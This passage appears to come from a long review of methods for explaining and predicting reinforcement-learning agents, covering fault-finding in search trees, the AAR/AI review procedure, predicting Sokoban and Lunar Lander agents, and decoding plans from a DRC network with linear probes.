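Seven graduate students then tried the method. All had taken a reinforcement learning course, but none had used the game or the interface before. After a 30-minute tutorial, they spent the rest of a two-hour session writing as many rules as they could. They had a sheet of example rules and had seen screenshots of faulty trees.

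The students wrote 126 rules. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues judged 98 of them sound, meaning that any match is definitely a fault. Another 12 were suspicions, which describe something unusual that deserves investigation. The remaining 16, about one in eight, were based on mistaken assumptions about the game, so their matches would not have indicated faults. The students made these mistakes even though they had technical training and had just learned how the game worked.

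Of the 110 usable rules, 61 dealt with cause and effect, including 26 about wins and losses that should have been impossible and 19 about troops without buildings. Another 22 tested symmetries, 20 tested whether a number was within its permitted range, and seven tested whether a quantity moved in the wrong direction. One student wrote that an agent whose top base has no health left should have no chance of winning in that lane, but the agent's predictions broke this rule. The developers had found much the same fault in 2021, when they saw that the search continued after a defeat.

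The researchers classed 76 of the usable rules, about two-thirds, as original. They traced five others to the example sheet and 30 to the screenshots, although these three figures add up to 111. One original rule, based on the relationship between unit types, was that the enemy base should lose health if the agent has banelings and the opponent has bought no immortal buildings. This was only a suspicion, but the researchers had not thought of rules of this form.

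The number of rules is a poor measure of how thoroughly someone tested the agent. One student wrote 41 of the 110 rules, but most of them checked the upper and lower limits of a few quantities. Another wrote only 13, which covered ten of the 15 subcategories the researchers identified. The study shows that people with AI training can write valid tests after half an hour of instruction, but the paper doesn't report how many of those tests exposed a fault.

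### Which errors matter

Both studies support the idea that people can check a step in a plan without understanding the whole decision. Someone who sees a damaged base recover in the tree knows that the prediction is wrong, whatever the other 3,199 states contain. Such checks are especially useful for futures that never happen, because a recorded game shows the true result of at most one of the 200 pairings at the first level of the tree, while a rule about base health applies to all of them.

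It is much harder to tell whether a wrong step affected the agent's choice. The agent won most of its games despite thousands of impossible predictions, so many must have been harmless. But search can make a model's errors worse, because it selects the action with the best predicted result, which may be the one the model overestimates most. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) found this in planners that use latent states. On all 82 problems where the search had replaced a working plan with a failing one and the two could be compared, the model scored the failing plan higher. The Tug of War developers could have corrected a faulty prediction and rerun the search to see whether the purchase changed. Neither paper reports such a test, or whether retraining on the faults improved the agent's play.

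An agent can make a bad decision by misjudging how much possible outcomes matter, and a rule about what can happen in the game would miss this kind of error. Lin, Lam and Fern describe an example from their own Tug of War agent, which doesn't search but learns to predict consequences such as the damage each unit type will do to each base. Facing a large attack in the bottom lane with 1,500 minerals to spend, the agent bought a single baneling building, then lost the base and the game. When the researchers broke down its preference, they found that the damage it expected banelings to do in the top lane had outweighed the benefit of defending the bottom one.

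The search procedure can also be at fault, so checking what the networks have learned isn't quite enough for this game. Lam and colleagues argue that it is enough, because an agent with perfect networks would play perfectly. But minimax lets the opponent respond to the agent's purchase, while in the real game both players buy at the same time. At decision 20, for example, the opponent in the tree responds to a purchase that includes an immortal by buying five marine buildings, but a real opponent could not have known about the immortal. The search also always makes the same choice in the same state, and a good player may need to be unpredictable when the units beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The agent could therefore be easy to exploit even if every prediction in the tree were correct.

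The studies also don't show how much the tree display contributed. The case study had no comparison group looking for faults with only the replay and the 20 estimated values. The CheckList study had no group that wrote rules without seeing a tree, and someone who has read the rules of Tug of War could think of "base health never rises" without one. The display probably helped most with comparing branches, since nobody could have spotted the differing marines in the untouched lane from a list of action values.

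The participants were also unusually well prepared, since the five people in the case study had built the system and the seven students had studied reinforcement learning. Alan Fern, who led the project, said that people who aren't AI experts can also use the interface to spot "common-sense violations" (quoted in Frandzel, 2022, *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks*). Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, studied fault-finding by people who knew the domain.

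## Whether other users find faults in the same search tree

The developers who found faults in the Tug of War agent already knew how its networks and search fitted together. Their colleagues at Oregon State University showed parts of the search tree to people who were familiar with strategy games but had never taken an AI course, and gave them a procedure for reviewing the agent's decisions.

### A review procedure from the US Army

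The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. A leader restates the aim of the exercise, asks the group what happened, and discusses with them what went wrong and what to do differently. Dodge and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit overall.

Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, adapted the review for a single person assessing an AI agent. They call the result After-Action Review for AI, or AAR/AI. It has seven steps:

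1. A facilitator explains the rules of the game and of the review.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. The assessor says what should happen next.
4. The assessor watches the game and describes what happened.
5. The assessor says why it happened, notes anything good, bad or interesting, and then sees the agent's explanation.
6. The assessor says what the agent should change, and whether they would let it make such decisions for them.
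7. After the last decision, the assessor fills in a questionnaire about the whole session.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat for each decision under review. An Army review is meant to improve the people it examines, whereas AAR/AI is meant to help someone decide when to rely on the agent and doesn't change the agent itself. The order of the steps matters because assessors commit to a prediction and a reason before they see the tree, so they have something to compare it with. Dodge and colleagues think making predictions also helped people learn by prompting them to explain the agent to themselves.

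Eleven students tried the procedure one at a time, using search trees on paper. Many said the questions kept their thinking organised, though some found them repetitive. Several read too much into the trees. One felt "certain" that the agent was trying to destroy a particular enemy base, but the search covered only the next two rounds, so the tree could not have shown a long-term plan.

### The full tree against a list of values

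Dodge and colleagues then compared two on-screen versions of the explanation. They randomly assigned 22 people to the versions. Judging by the participant labels in the paper, each group had 11 people. Everyone reviewed the same seven decisions from a game that the agent won.

One group could explore a tree that initially showed the agent's five best purchases and the predicted future for the best one. Users could open the futures of the others. The other group saw only the same purchases and their estimated values, which is all a model-free agent could provide. Both versions came from the same planning agent, so only the explanation differed.

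Screen recordings survived for 21 participants. Ten of them (five in each group) only moved around the diagram and zoomed, so they saw only what the designers had chosen for the opening view. Five people with the tree opened 50 more futures between them, most often the one for the second-best purchase. Four of these five tended to open several futures until the screen was full and then scan up and down. Five people with the list of values added 155 purchases to it, and some dragged similar purchases together to compare them.

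The researchers then identified 50 written answers, out of 132, that clearly drew on the explanation, and sorted their content into three categories. The category counts add up to 68, so some answers evidently belonged to more than one. The table also gives median scores from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire that 15 of the participants completed.

| Measure | List of values | Full tree |
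|---|---|---|
| Statements reporting what the explanation showed | 7 | 23 |
| Inferences about the agent | 9 | 16 |
| Reports of a fault or a confusing explanation | 4 | 9 |
| Mental demand | 14.5 | 11 |
| Effort | 15.5 | 13 |
| Frustration | 3 | 9 |

People with the list reported four faults, all of them objections to the agent's strategy. Three were about its failure to spend its minerals in round 36. People with the tree also objected to strategy, but some compared the agent's predictions with what happened. One wrote that the agent had been wrong about the number of marines. Another noticed that it had strengthened the bottom lane against an attack, but the attack came in the top lane, where the enemy then had the advantage. A list of values gives people little to compare with what happened, because even a 90 percent chance of winning can be a correct estimate when the agent loses.

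Dodge and colleagues call this falsification, but a wrong prediction is not always a fault. If the opponent departs from the worst-case reply that minimax assumes and the agent ends up better off, the search has worked as intended. The top-lane attack is stronger evidence of a fault, because the agent ended up in trouble after a reply that it had rated less dangerous, though the randomness of the battles could partly explain this.

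The totals of 48 statements against 20 are also weak evidence of better understanding. A tree gives people more to write about, and the biggest difference was in statements that only reported its contents. A comment about a predicted state is also easier to trace to the explanation than a comment about strategy. The participants predicted each decision before seeing it, but the paper doesn't compare how accurately the two groups predicted. Dodge and colleagues say the study was too small for a statistical comparison.

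In the workload scores, people with the tree reported less mental demand and effort but more frustration. Perhaps the predicted states saved them from guessing at the agent's reasons, but two minutes was too short to explore each explanation. With only 15 responses, the differences could also be due to chance.

Participants in both studies wanted information that the display left out. One asked where the percentages came from, which the tree cannot show. Others wanted to know why the agent hadn't spent all its minerals. "Spend everything" is an obvious kind of action to a player, but the agent has no such category, and the display included only the purchases the agent ranked highest. Dodge and colleagues suggest letting users search for every action of a given kind. Another participant asked to see the agent's worst option alongside its best.

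### The same tree with and without the procedure

Khanna and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 65 people who each had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and no training in AI. All participants saw the same part of the search tree at two decisions in a game the agent lost. This part covered five of the 20 purchases: the two best, the two worst and one from the middle. Participants had 10 to 40 minutes per decision to mark and describe any problems they found in the agent's reasoning.

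The researchers had chosen this part of the tree because it contained ten known faults. Five were wrong predictions by the world model, and five were wrong estimates by the value function. All ten began as the agent's own errors, but people in pilot sessions rarely noticed the subtler ones, so the researchers exaggerated nine of them. In one fault, the world model predicted that four marine buildings would lead to 21 marines in the lane.

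The 33 people in the AAR/AI group followed the procedure. The other 32 in effect followed part of it, because they also learned the rules and the agent's objective, predicted what it would do and described what it did. Only the AAR/AI group had to say why the agent had acted as it did and what it should change. People in that group also answered similar questions about each problem they reported, and could add their own label. They had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, while the comparison group could move freely.

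Each fault was worth two points, one for marking the right place and one for describing the fault. Recall is the share of the 20 available points that a person earned. Precision is the points earned divided by twice the number of reports the person made.

| Average per person | Comparison group | AAR/AI group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 6.3 | 13.2 | < 0.0001 |
| Recall, all faults | 8.0% | 23.3% | < 0.0001 |
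| Recall, value-function faults | 7.5% | 20.8% | 0.0035 |
| Recall, world-model faults | 8.6% | 25.8% | < 0.001 |
| Precision, all faults | 11.6% | 17.9% | 0.046 |

People who followed the procedure earned nearly three times as many points. They reported about twice as many problems, and a larger share of their reports was correct, so they were not just marking everything. The difference was large for recall (1.12 standard deviations) but moderate for precision (0.51), where it was only just significant.

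Khanna and colleagues also state that the AAR/AI group was almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. The figure is an odds ratio of 5.9, which can be much larger than the ratio of probabilities. Odds are the chance of finding a fault divided by the chance of missing it. If 10 percent of one group and 40 percent of another find a fault, the odds are 1 to 9 and 2 to 3. The odds ratio is then 6, although people in the second group are only four times as likely to find the fault.

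More people in the AAR/AI group than in the comparison group found each of the ten faults. Nobody in the comparison group found the one fault that was visible only by comparing branches, like the developers' mismatched marines. In that fault, one predicted future had one fewer marine in the top lane than two others with the same purchases there. It was also the only fault the researchers had not exaggerated, so it may have been hard to find because it was small, because it required a comparison, or both.

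The procedure helped with both types of fault, although the paper's list appears to swap the types of two faults. It attributes an immortal without a building to the value function and a wrong chance of winning to the world model. The swap probably doesn't affect the conclusion, because the benefit is similar for both types.

More than 80 percent of the reports counted against precision, but they were not necessarily mistaken. The researchers told participants, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem," but gave credit only for the ten known faults. A sensible objection to the agent's strategy counted against precision, as would a real error that was not on the list. The AAR/AI group also labeled 70 entries as not problems after all.

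The low recall is more worrying. Even with the procedure, people earned less than a quarter of the points, although most of the faults were exaggerated and the researchers had selected a small part of the tree for them to examine. Khanna and colleagues suspect that the two-hour sessions were too short. Someone examining the full tree of 3,200 states would need even more time, or a way to search it automatically.

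It is unclear which part of the procedure helped. The AAR/AI group spent significantly longer on both decisions, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time alone. A comparison group that had to spend the same time on each row would help settle this. Among the 51 people who completed the workload questionnaire, the extra work did not make the task feel significantly harder. In the AAR/AI group, people whose labels referred to predictions, counting or game concepts tended to score higher (correlations of 0.46 to 0.54). The labels may have helped them recognise patterns, but people who understood the faults better may also have written better labels.

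Everyone had the same tree, so the experiment measures how much the procedure helps people who already have a tree and cannot show how much the tree itself helped. The comparison group's recall was 8 percent, which suggests that a tree is of limited use without a systematic way to read it.

None of the three AAR/AI papers compares people who see a search tree with people who get no explanation. The comparison with a list of values comes closest. Finding faults would be a poor test of this difference, because the faults are inside the tree and people who can't see it have nowhere to mark them. A fairer test would use a task both groups could do, such as judging when to overrule the agent.

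### Saliency maps and reward bars against no explanation

The same laboratory did include a group without explanations in an earlier experiment, but its agent was model-free and had no search tree. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, had 124 people without AI training watch an agent play a simple game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent's tank had to attack something in one of four quadrants. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost them when it or its friends suffered damage. (Koujalgi and colleagues later rescored these predictions.)

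There were four groups. One saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. A saliency map highlights the parts of the situation that most affect the agent's estimates. The program changes one feature at a time, for instance by turning an enemy into a friend, and measures how much an estimate changes. Reward bars divide the estimated value of an action into types of reward, such as points for destroying an enemy fort. If $Q_c(s,a)$ is the future reward of type $c$ that the agent expects from action $a$ in state $s$, then the total is

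$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The bars show what an action is expected to gain and lose, but they don't show the sequence of events that would lead there.

At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions. The researchers gave up to 25 points for each of four basic principles, and added or deducted small amounts for other details. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply a difference of about 23 points, or roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation.

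Each explanation may still be useful by itself. Participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored significantly higher on average than those who did not (p = 0.012). The evidence for a similar benefit from saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). Both comparisons include the group that saw both explanations, so they cannot show how well either works alone.

The reward bars also exposed a fault in the agent. It predicted large penalties for harming its friends even when it was attacking an enemy, because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. Only eight people noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars. People can therefore find some faults without a search tree if the display breaks a value into meaningful parts.

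The explanations also had drawbacks. A longer account of the experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), reports that people who saw reward bars found the task more mentally demanding than people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007). People who saw both explanations felt more time pressure than the separate effects of the maps and bars would predict (p = 0.015). They also ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with ten for the other three groups combined.

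Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. Participants predicted each decision before seeing its explanation, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier ones. No group's predictions improved over the game. On four decisions, at least three-quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly. On two others, when the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than the 25 percent expected from guessing.

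Reward bars seemed to help when the agent ignored an enemy tank that was threatening a friend. Most people expected it to attack the tank, but the bars showed that none of the six reward types was for damaging or destroying tanks. On three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. On one of these, a participant without explanations correctly chose the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations chose wrongly after considering the agent's own health, which targets were enemies, and the agent's preference for healthier targets. That preference was one of the principles that earned points in the written descriptions.

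## How much an agent's plan reveals about its next actions

In the tank game that Anderson and colleagues used, explanations helped people describe the agent but not predict its actions. The explanations may have contained too little information about future actions, or people may have been unable to use that information. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, avoided the second problem by giving agents' plans to trained neural networks instead of people. If a network predicts an agent's actions well from its plan, the plan must contain the necessary information, whether or not a person could extract it.

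### Four agents and a box-pushing puzzle

The agents played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so it helps to look ahead.

Chung and colleagues compared four agents. Two plan explicitly, one appears to plan implicitly, and one does not plan. They gave the predictor part of each agent's inner state, which is their term for the computations behind the agent's current action.

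| Agent | How it chooses a move | What the predictor received |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Tree search on a learned world model | The most visited rollout |
| Thinker | Rollouts in a learned world model | All the rollouts |
| DRC | A network with memory and no built-in search, which behaves as if it plans | The activations in its memory |
| IMPALA | A network with no search and no sign of planning | The activations of the last layer that processes the maze |

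For each agent, a baseline predictor received only the current state and the action the agent had just chosen. A second predictor also received the agent's inner state. The researchers tested both on puzzles that were not in the training data.

The first target was the agent's next five actions. If $S_t$ is the current state and $A_t$ the current action, the predictor estimates

$$P(A_{t+1}, A_{t+2}, A_{t+3}, A_{t+4}, A_{t+5} \mid S_t, A_t)$$

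The five actions to be predicted come after the current one, which is already known, so the agent has not yet chosen any of them. A prediction is correct only if all five are right. With four possible directions for each action, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences.

The second target was whether the agent would step on a marked blue square within five steps. Such a square can stand for any event that people want to foresee, such as a self-driving car running a red light. Plain accuracy is a poor score for rare events, because a predictor that always answered "no" would usually be right. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision $p$ (the share of predicted events that happen) and recall $r$ (the share of events that the predictor catches):

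$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

A predictor that never catches an event scores zero.

### What the plans added

Chung and colleagues report that the predictor's accuracy on five-action sequences rose from 40 to 87 percent when it was given MuZero's plan. If errors were independent, the accuracy per action would be the fifth root of these figures, or about 83 percent without the plan and 97 percent with it. The true accuracy per action is probably lower, because errors cluster when one wrong guess about which box the agent will push next spoils several predictions at once.

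The activations of DRC and IMPALA helped less. The improvement was moderate for DRC, while for IMPALA it was moderate according to the paper but minimal according to the researchers' conference slides. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a possible reason for DRC's smaller gain. It found that probes for a DRC agent's action one to ten steps ahead barely beat a baseline, because the agent doesn't store its plan as a sequence of actions.

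The activations may still contain the information needed to predict the agent's moves. Sokoban has fixed rules, so a DRC agent's memory, its network and the maze together determine its later moves, apart from any randomness in how it picks them. The baseline predictor also received the whole maze, which in principle is enough to work out what a good player would do. Rollouts are easier to use because they already list actions in order, whereas a predictor that receives activations has to learn what they mean from a limited number of examples. More data or a better predictor might narrow the gap.

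Results for the blue square were more uneven. Plans from the explicit planners significantly improved the predictions, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not. Chung and colleagues suggest that these two agents ignore the square because it is irrelevant to their task. The square is irrelevant to MuZero and Thinker too, but their rollouts contain a route, so an observer can check whether it crosses the square. A probe can find only what the network represents in some form. Readable plans therefore have a practical advantage, since people may worry about events that an agent's designers never included in its rewards.

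### Running the agent forward instead

There is another way to predict an agent without reading its inner state, provided that the observer has a copy of it. The observer trains a separate world model of the environment and lets the copy act inside it:

1. Start the simulator in the current state and apply the agent's current action.
2. Give the predicted state to the copy and record the action it chooses.
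3. Apply that action in the simulator and repeat until the simulation has covered the next five actions.
4. Give the simulated sequence to the predictor, along with the real state and action.

With a perfect simulator, repeated runs would reproduce the real probabilities of every action and event. Someone could then predict whether the agent will step on a given square by counting how often it does so in simulation. This method treats the agent as a black box, so it works just as well for an agent with no plan.

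Chung and colleagues used this method on DRC and IMPALA. With a good simulator, it predicted these agents' actions even better than plans predicted those of MuZero and Thinker. This makes sense because the simulation runs the agent's own network at each later state, whereas a plan records the agent's earlier expectation of what it would do there. Sokoban also suits this method because its rules are simple enough for a network to learn accurately.

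A weakness of this comparison is that it tests simulations on two agents and plans on two others, and some agents may be easier to predict than others by any method. Simulating MuZero as well would have allowed a direct comparison, but each simulated step would need a new tree search. If a planner takes one second per move, simulating five moves would take five seconds, and the real agent may have made those moves by then.

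The researchers then made the world models worse by using a smaller model, adding randomness to the environment, and hiding part of the maze from view. Predictions of actions from simulations generally lost more accuracy than predictions from plans. The results for the blue square were mixed.

A simulator's errors build up because if it puts a box one square away from its true position, the copy of the agent responds to the wrong position, and its next action takes the simulation further from reality. A planner's world model contains similar errors, but the planner uses that same model to choose its actions, so an observer who can see what the model wrongly predicts can still predict what the planner will do. According to the slides, another reason is that explicit planners learn to cope with the flaws in their world models during training, whereas DRC and IMPALA never had to act inside a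 faulty one.

A crude simulator can be good enough over a short time. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, show human supervisors where a simulated car is heading so that they can take over before it crashes. The program assumes that the car will repeat its current steering and acceleration for ten steps, or one second, and draws the path in green dots if it is safe and red dots if it leads to a collision. A version for real roads uses a simple formula for the car's motion and treats all other traffic as stationary. When an automated supervisor replaced the human, agents trained with this version completed 78 percent of test drives, compared with 81 percent for agents trained with the full simulator.

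In training with a human supervisor, the method reached a 76 percent success rate, with the human in control for 29 percent of the steps. The best competing method reached 46 percent, with the human in control for 49 percent of the steps. But Cai and colleagues compared ways for the car to learn from its supervisor, not supervisors with and without the dots, so we can't tell from this result how much the display helped.

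Observers who have neither the agent's plan nor a copy of the agent must predict its actions from its past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical bounds on how accurate these predictions can be in new environments, assuming that a world model guides the agent. Agents that appear to behave the same way in familiar situations may have different world models and so act differently in unfamiliar ones.

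### Why a plan can still mislead

MuZero searches again from the new position after each move, so it may not follow its earlier plan. The new search can look a step further ahead and may find that the planned route leads to a stuck box. When two routes are almost equally good, a few extra visits during the search can change which one the agent chooses.

The later steps of a plan are also less reliable because the search has examined them less. Suppose a search runs 50 simulations and half the visits to each position continue along the best line. About 25 simulations then support the first move, 12 the second, 6 the third and 3 the fourth. By the fifth move, only one or two remain, and the plan is little more than the network's first guess. Drawing the whole route as a uniform line would hide this, so it would be more accurate to fade the line as the visit counts fall.

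The 87 percent figure measures how often the trained predictor was right, which could differ from how often MuZero followed its plan. The predictor's input included the maze as well as the plan, so it could learn to recognise situations in which the agent tends to depart from its plan. A person who takes a displayed plan literally would not account for this and might predict less accurately.

A designer could make the agent carry out several planned steps before it searches again. The displayed plan would then reliably predict those steps, but the agent would be slower to correct its mistakes.

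### From trained predictors to people

People were not shown MuZero's plan in this study. They might gain less from it than a network does, because they see a few examples rather than thousands and may not have time to read a rollout at every step. They might also need it less, since anyone who understands Sokoban can guess that the agent is about to push the nearest box towards a target.

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025), people predicted almost the same thing without seeing a plan. The 25 participants watched 20 steps of another person's moves in a grid of walls and coloured blocks, then predicted the next five. The study also tested a program that uses a language model to write short scripts that fit the observed moves, then predicts from the most likely scripts. It matched people's overall accuracy in predicting human moves. It did better than people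 on some repetitive patterns, such as moving in an L-shape, but people did much better when the player had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. If people already infer goals well, a displayed plan should help most when the goal is obvious but the route is not, or when the agent pursues its goal in an unusual way.

Written explanations can also improve people's predictions. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched an agent without knowing its pattern of behaviour, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. Their predictions were significantly more accurate with explanations that a language model wrote using the paper's method than with no explanation or with two simpler kinds. A sentence or two could describe the agent's pattern of behaviour, so a similar gain is less likely for an agent whose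 next move depends on a long calculation.

### Predicting whether a spacecraft will land

In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that reaches an obvious goal in an unusual way. They recruited 119 students to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags. After 30 practice rounds, the students watched recordings of 20 landing attempts by an AI and 20 by a human. Each recording stopped 50 to 75 percent of the way through, and the students guessed whether the landing would succeed. They earned money for correct guesses but didn't learn which ones were correct.

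The AI was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers matched the success rates of the AI and human recordings, so success rates could not explain any difference in predictability. About half of the students knew whether the AI or a human was flying, and the others did not.

| Correct guesses | AI | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landings, operator known | 61.6% | 69.8% |
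| Failed landings, operator known | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Successful landings, operator unknown | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Failed landings, operator unknown | 57.5% | 66.2% |

The students were worse at predicting the AI than the human players in all four comparisons, by about nine percentage points overall. Knowing who was flying made no significant difference, so the gap does not come from people's beliefs about AI. The researchers attribute the gap to flying style. Human players usually steadied the craft above the landing pad and then descended, while the AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide along the ground into place, which may look like a failed landing to a human player.

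The students did even worse with the AI than these figures suggest, because always answering "success" would have scored 60 percent, the share of landings that succeeded. Weighted by that success rate, the figures in the table give the students about 58 or 59 percent for the AI and 66 to 68 percent for the human operator. After watching at least half of each AI landing, they did no better than someone giving the same answer every time, although they did not know the success rate and so couldn't have known that this strategy would work.

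The students also didn't notice the difference. When Kandul and colleagues asked them how many guesses they had got right, they gave about the same estimate for the AI as for the human operator. Students who were better at landing the craft themselves did not predict either operator better, but they thought they did. Training supervisors to do a task may therefore make them more confident without making them better at foreseeing an AI's failures. The study involved only one AI and one game. Most students also rarely landed successfully in practice, so more experienced players might predict better.

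A display of the intended path might have helped by showing students that the slide was deliberate, but it would not necessarily have shown them whether the slide would work. A planning agent chooses the actions that it predicts will succeed, so the plan for a landing that ends in a crash may look as promising as the plan for a safe one. MuZero's plans helped to predict actions, but to predict failure, an observer needs a reason to doubt the plan, such as an impossible state in the search tree.

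### Making the behaviour itself easier to anticipate

A designer can have the agent choose a plan that people will guess, instead of displaying its plan. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, Fisac, Liu and colleagues call a plan t-predictable if someone who knows the goal and has seen the first $t$ actions can infer the rest. Their robot has to visit several targets in any order. The first move of the shortest route may leave several sensible orders for the remaining targets, while a slightly longer route can begin with a move that leaves only one sensible order.

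The planner assumes that people expect cheap routes but allow for some inefficiency. It estimates the probability that an observer will guess the rest of plan $a$ as

$$P_t(a)=\frac{e^{-\beta c(a_{t+1:T})}}{\sum_{\tilde a} e^{-\beta c(\tilde a_{t+1:T})}}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the remaining route, and the sum covers every way to finish the task from that point. A larger $\beta$ means the observer expects the robot to be more efficient. Take $\beta = 1$ and suppose only two orders are possible after the first target. If their lengths are 10 and 10.2, the observer will guess the shorter one with about 55 percent probability. If another first target leaves routes of 11 and 14, the robot travels further, but the probability rises to 95 percent, which makes it much easier to predict.

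In an online experiment with 200 people, the formula's estimates correlated strongly with how often people guessed the full order (r = 0.87). People who had seen one target predicted best when the robot had planned for an observer who would see one. Planning for an observer who would see two targets led to more accurate predictions than taking the shortest route, but not significantly more accurate than planning for one, and the robot's odd opening moves frustrated people. In a second experiment, 14 people steered a small robot to help a larger one, which required reaching the larger robot's later targets before it did. They completed the task more often when the larger robot planned to be predictable after one target, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with a robot that planned this way.

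Later methods train agents to behave more regularly. In *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a trained model predicted the resulting agents' actions three to ten steps ahead more accurately than it predicted other agents' actions. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) rewards similar regularity but warns that this can harm performance when a task needs complex behaviour. Regular movements may still surprise a person, even when a model can predict them easily. The lunar lander, for example, could slide the same way on every landing.

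*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that models of predictability often assume that the observer and the robot agree on what makes one action preferable to another. It proposes learning people's expectations directly, by asking them to demonstrate the movements they would choose and recording when they correct the robot.

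## Plans that must be decoded from a neural network

If an agent without built-in search does plan, its plan exists only as activations, which someone has to translate before people can read it. Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their Sokoban agent was a DRC, the type of network whose activations had improved predictions less than explicit plans did.

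### Reading a plan square by square

The agent plays on a board of 8 × 8 squares. Its memory has three layers, each laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The network updates all three layers three times before each move, and each update is called a tick. The researchers guessed that a planning network would keep track of two things at every square:

- Agent approach direction: the direction in which the agent will next enter the square, or "never" if it won't enter it again.
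- Box push direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't do so again.

Nobody can know these answers until the puzzle is over. The researchers therefore recorded 3,000 puzzles, went back to label every square at every step, and trained linear probes to predict the labels from the activations. For each possible answer $k$ (up, down, left, right or never), the probe multiplies the 32 numbers at the square, $g$, by 32 learned weights, $w_k$, and adds up the results:

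$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

Each probe predicts the answer with the highest score. A probe has only 160 parameters, shared across all squares, so it can hardly solve Sokoban by itself. As a baseline, the researchers trained similar probes on the contents of the board instead of the activations.

About nine in ten squares are labeled "never" for box pushes, so the table gives F1 scores instead of accuracy. Each score is an average over the five labels and is based on activations from the middle layer.

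| Input to the probe | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Board contents at the square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Activations in a 3 × 3 patch | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Board contents in a 3 × 3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

A wider view of the board improves the baseline a lot, but neighbouring activations add little. The network evidently stores most of what it has computed about a square in the activations at that square.

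The predictions form a map of the plan when drawn as arrows on the board. The map doesn't show which box the agent will push first. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, it shows only the first crossing. An observer can see where each box should end up but has to work out the order of the moves.

### One plan as it forms

In one level that the researchers designed, the first decoded map shows the upper-left box going down through a corridor to the target nearest the centre. This is the shortest route, but it would make the puzzle unsolvable because the box would block the corridor. The agent could not reach the box's left side to push it along, and would be cut off from another box and target at the lower left. Within the first six ticks, or two moves, a longer route around the corridor replaces the arrows through it.

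The map shows that the plan changed, but not why. A search tree would still contain the rejected route, its low value and the states that led to that value. Here the researchers inferred the reason from the board. They did the same for a level in which the network first planned to push two boxes to one target, then redirected the box that could go to another target.

They also tested whether plans generally improve with time. When they held the agent still for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks, the decoded maps became better predictions of what it later did. In another set of levels, the obvious first push sealed off a corridor that had a box at its far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. One would expect this if the plan has to spread back from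 the far end before it can affect the first move.

The maps often contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route. Most of these mistakes involve the agent's own walking between pushes, and nearly all disappear within a few moves. Someone who sees a broken route can't easily tell whether the probe misread the activations, the network was still working, or the plan was faulty. Mistakes that persist are more informative. In two of five published examples, the researchers removed a wall to open a shortcut, and the decoded plan still showed the old, longer route.

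### Whether the agent uses what the probe reads

A probe may find information that the agent doesn't use to make decisions. For example, the activations could predict a box's route because they encode something correlated with that route. Researchers can test this by editing the activations so that the probe decodes a different plan, then checking whether the agent follows that plan.

Bush and colleagues edited a square by adding the probe's own weights to its numbers:

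$$g' = g + w_k$$

Adding the weight vector $w_k$ raises the score for answer $k$ by $\lVert w_k\rVert^2$, the vector's squared length. The researchers used levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for a direction to the start of the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels where the agent had to choose its own path and 200 where it had to choose a path for a box. For comparison, they also added random vectors of similar size.

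| Edited layer | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe weights | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

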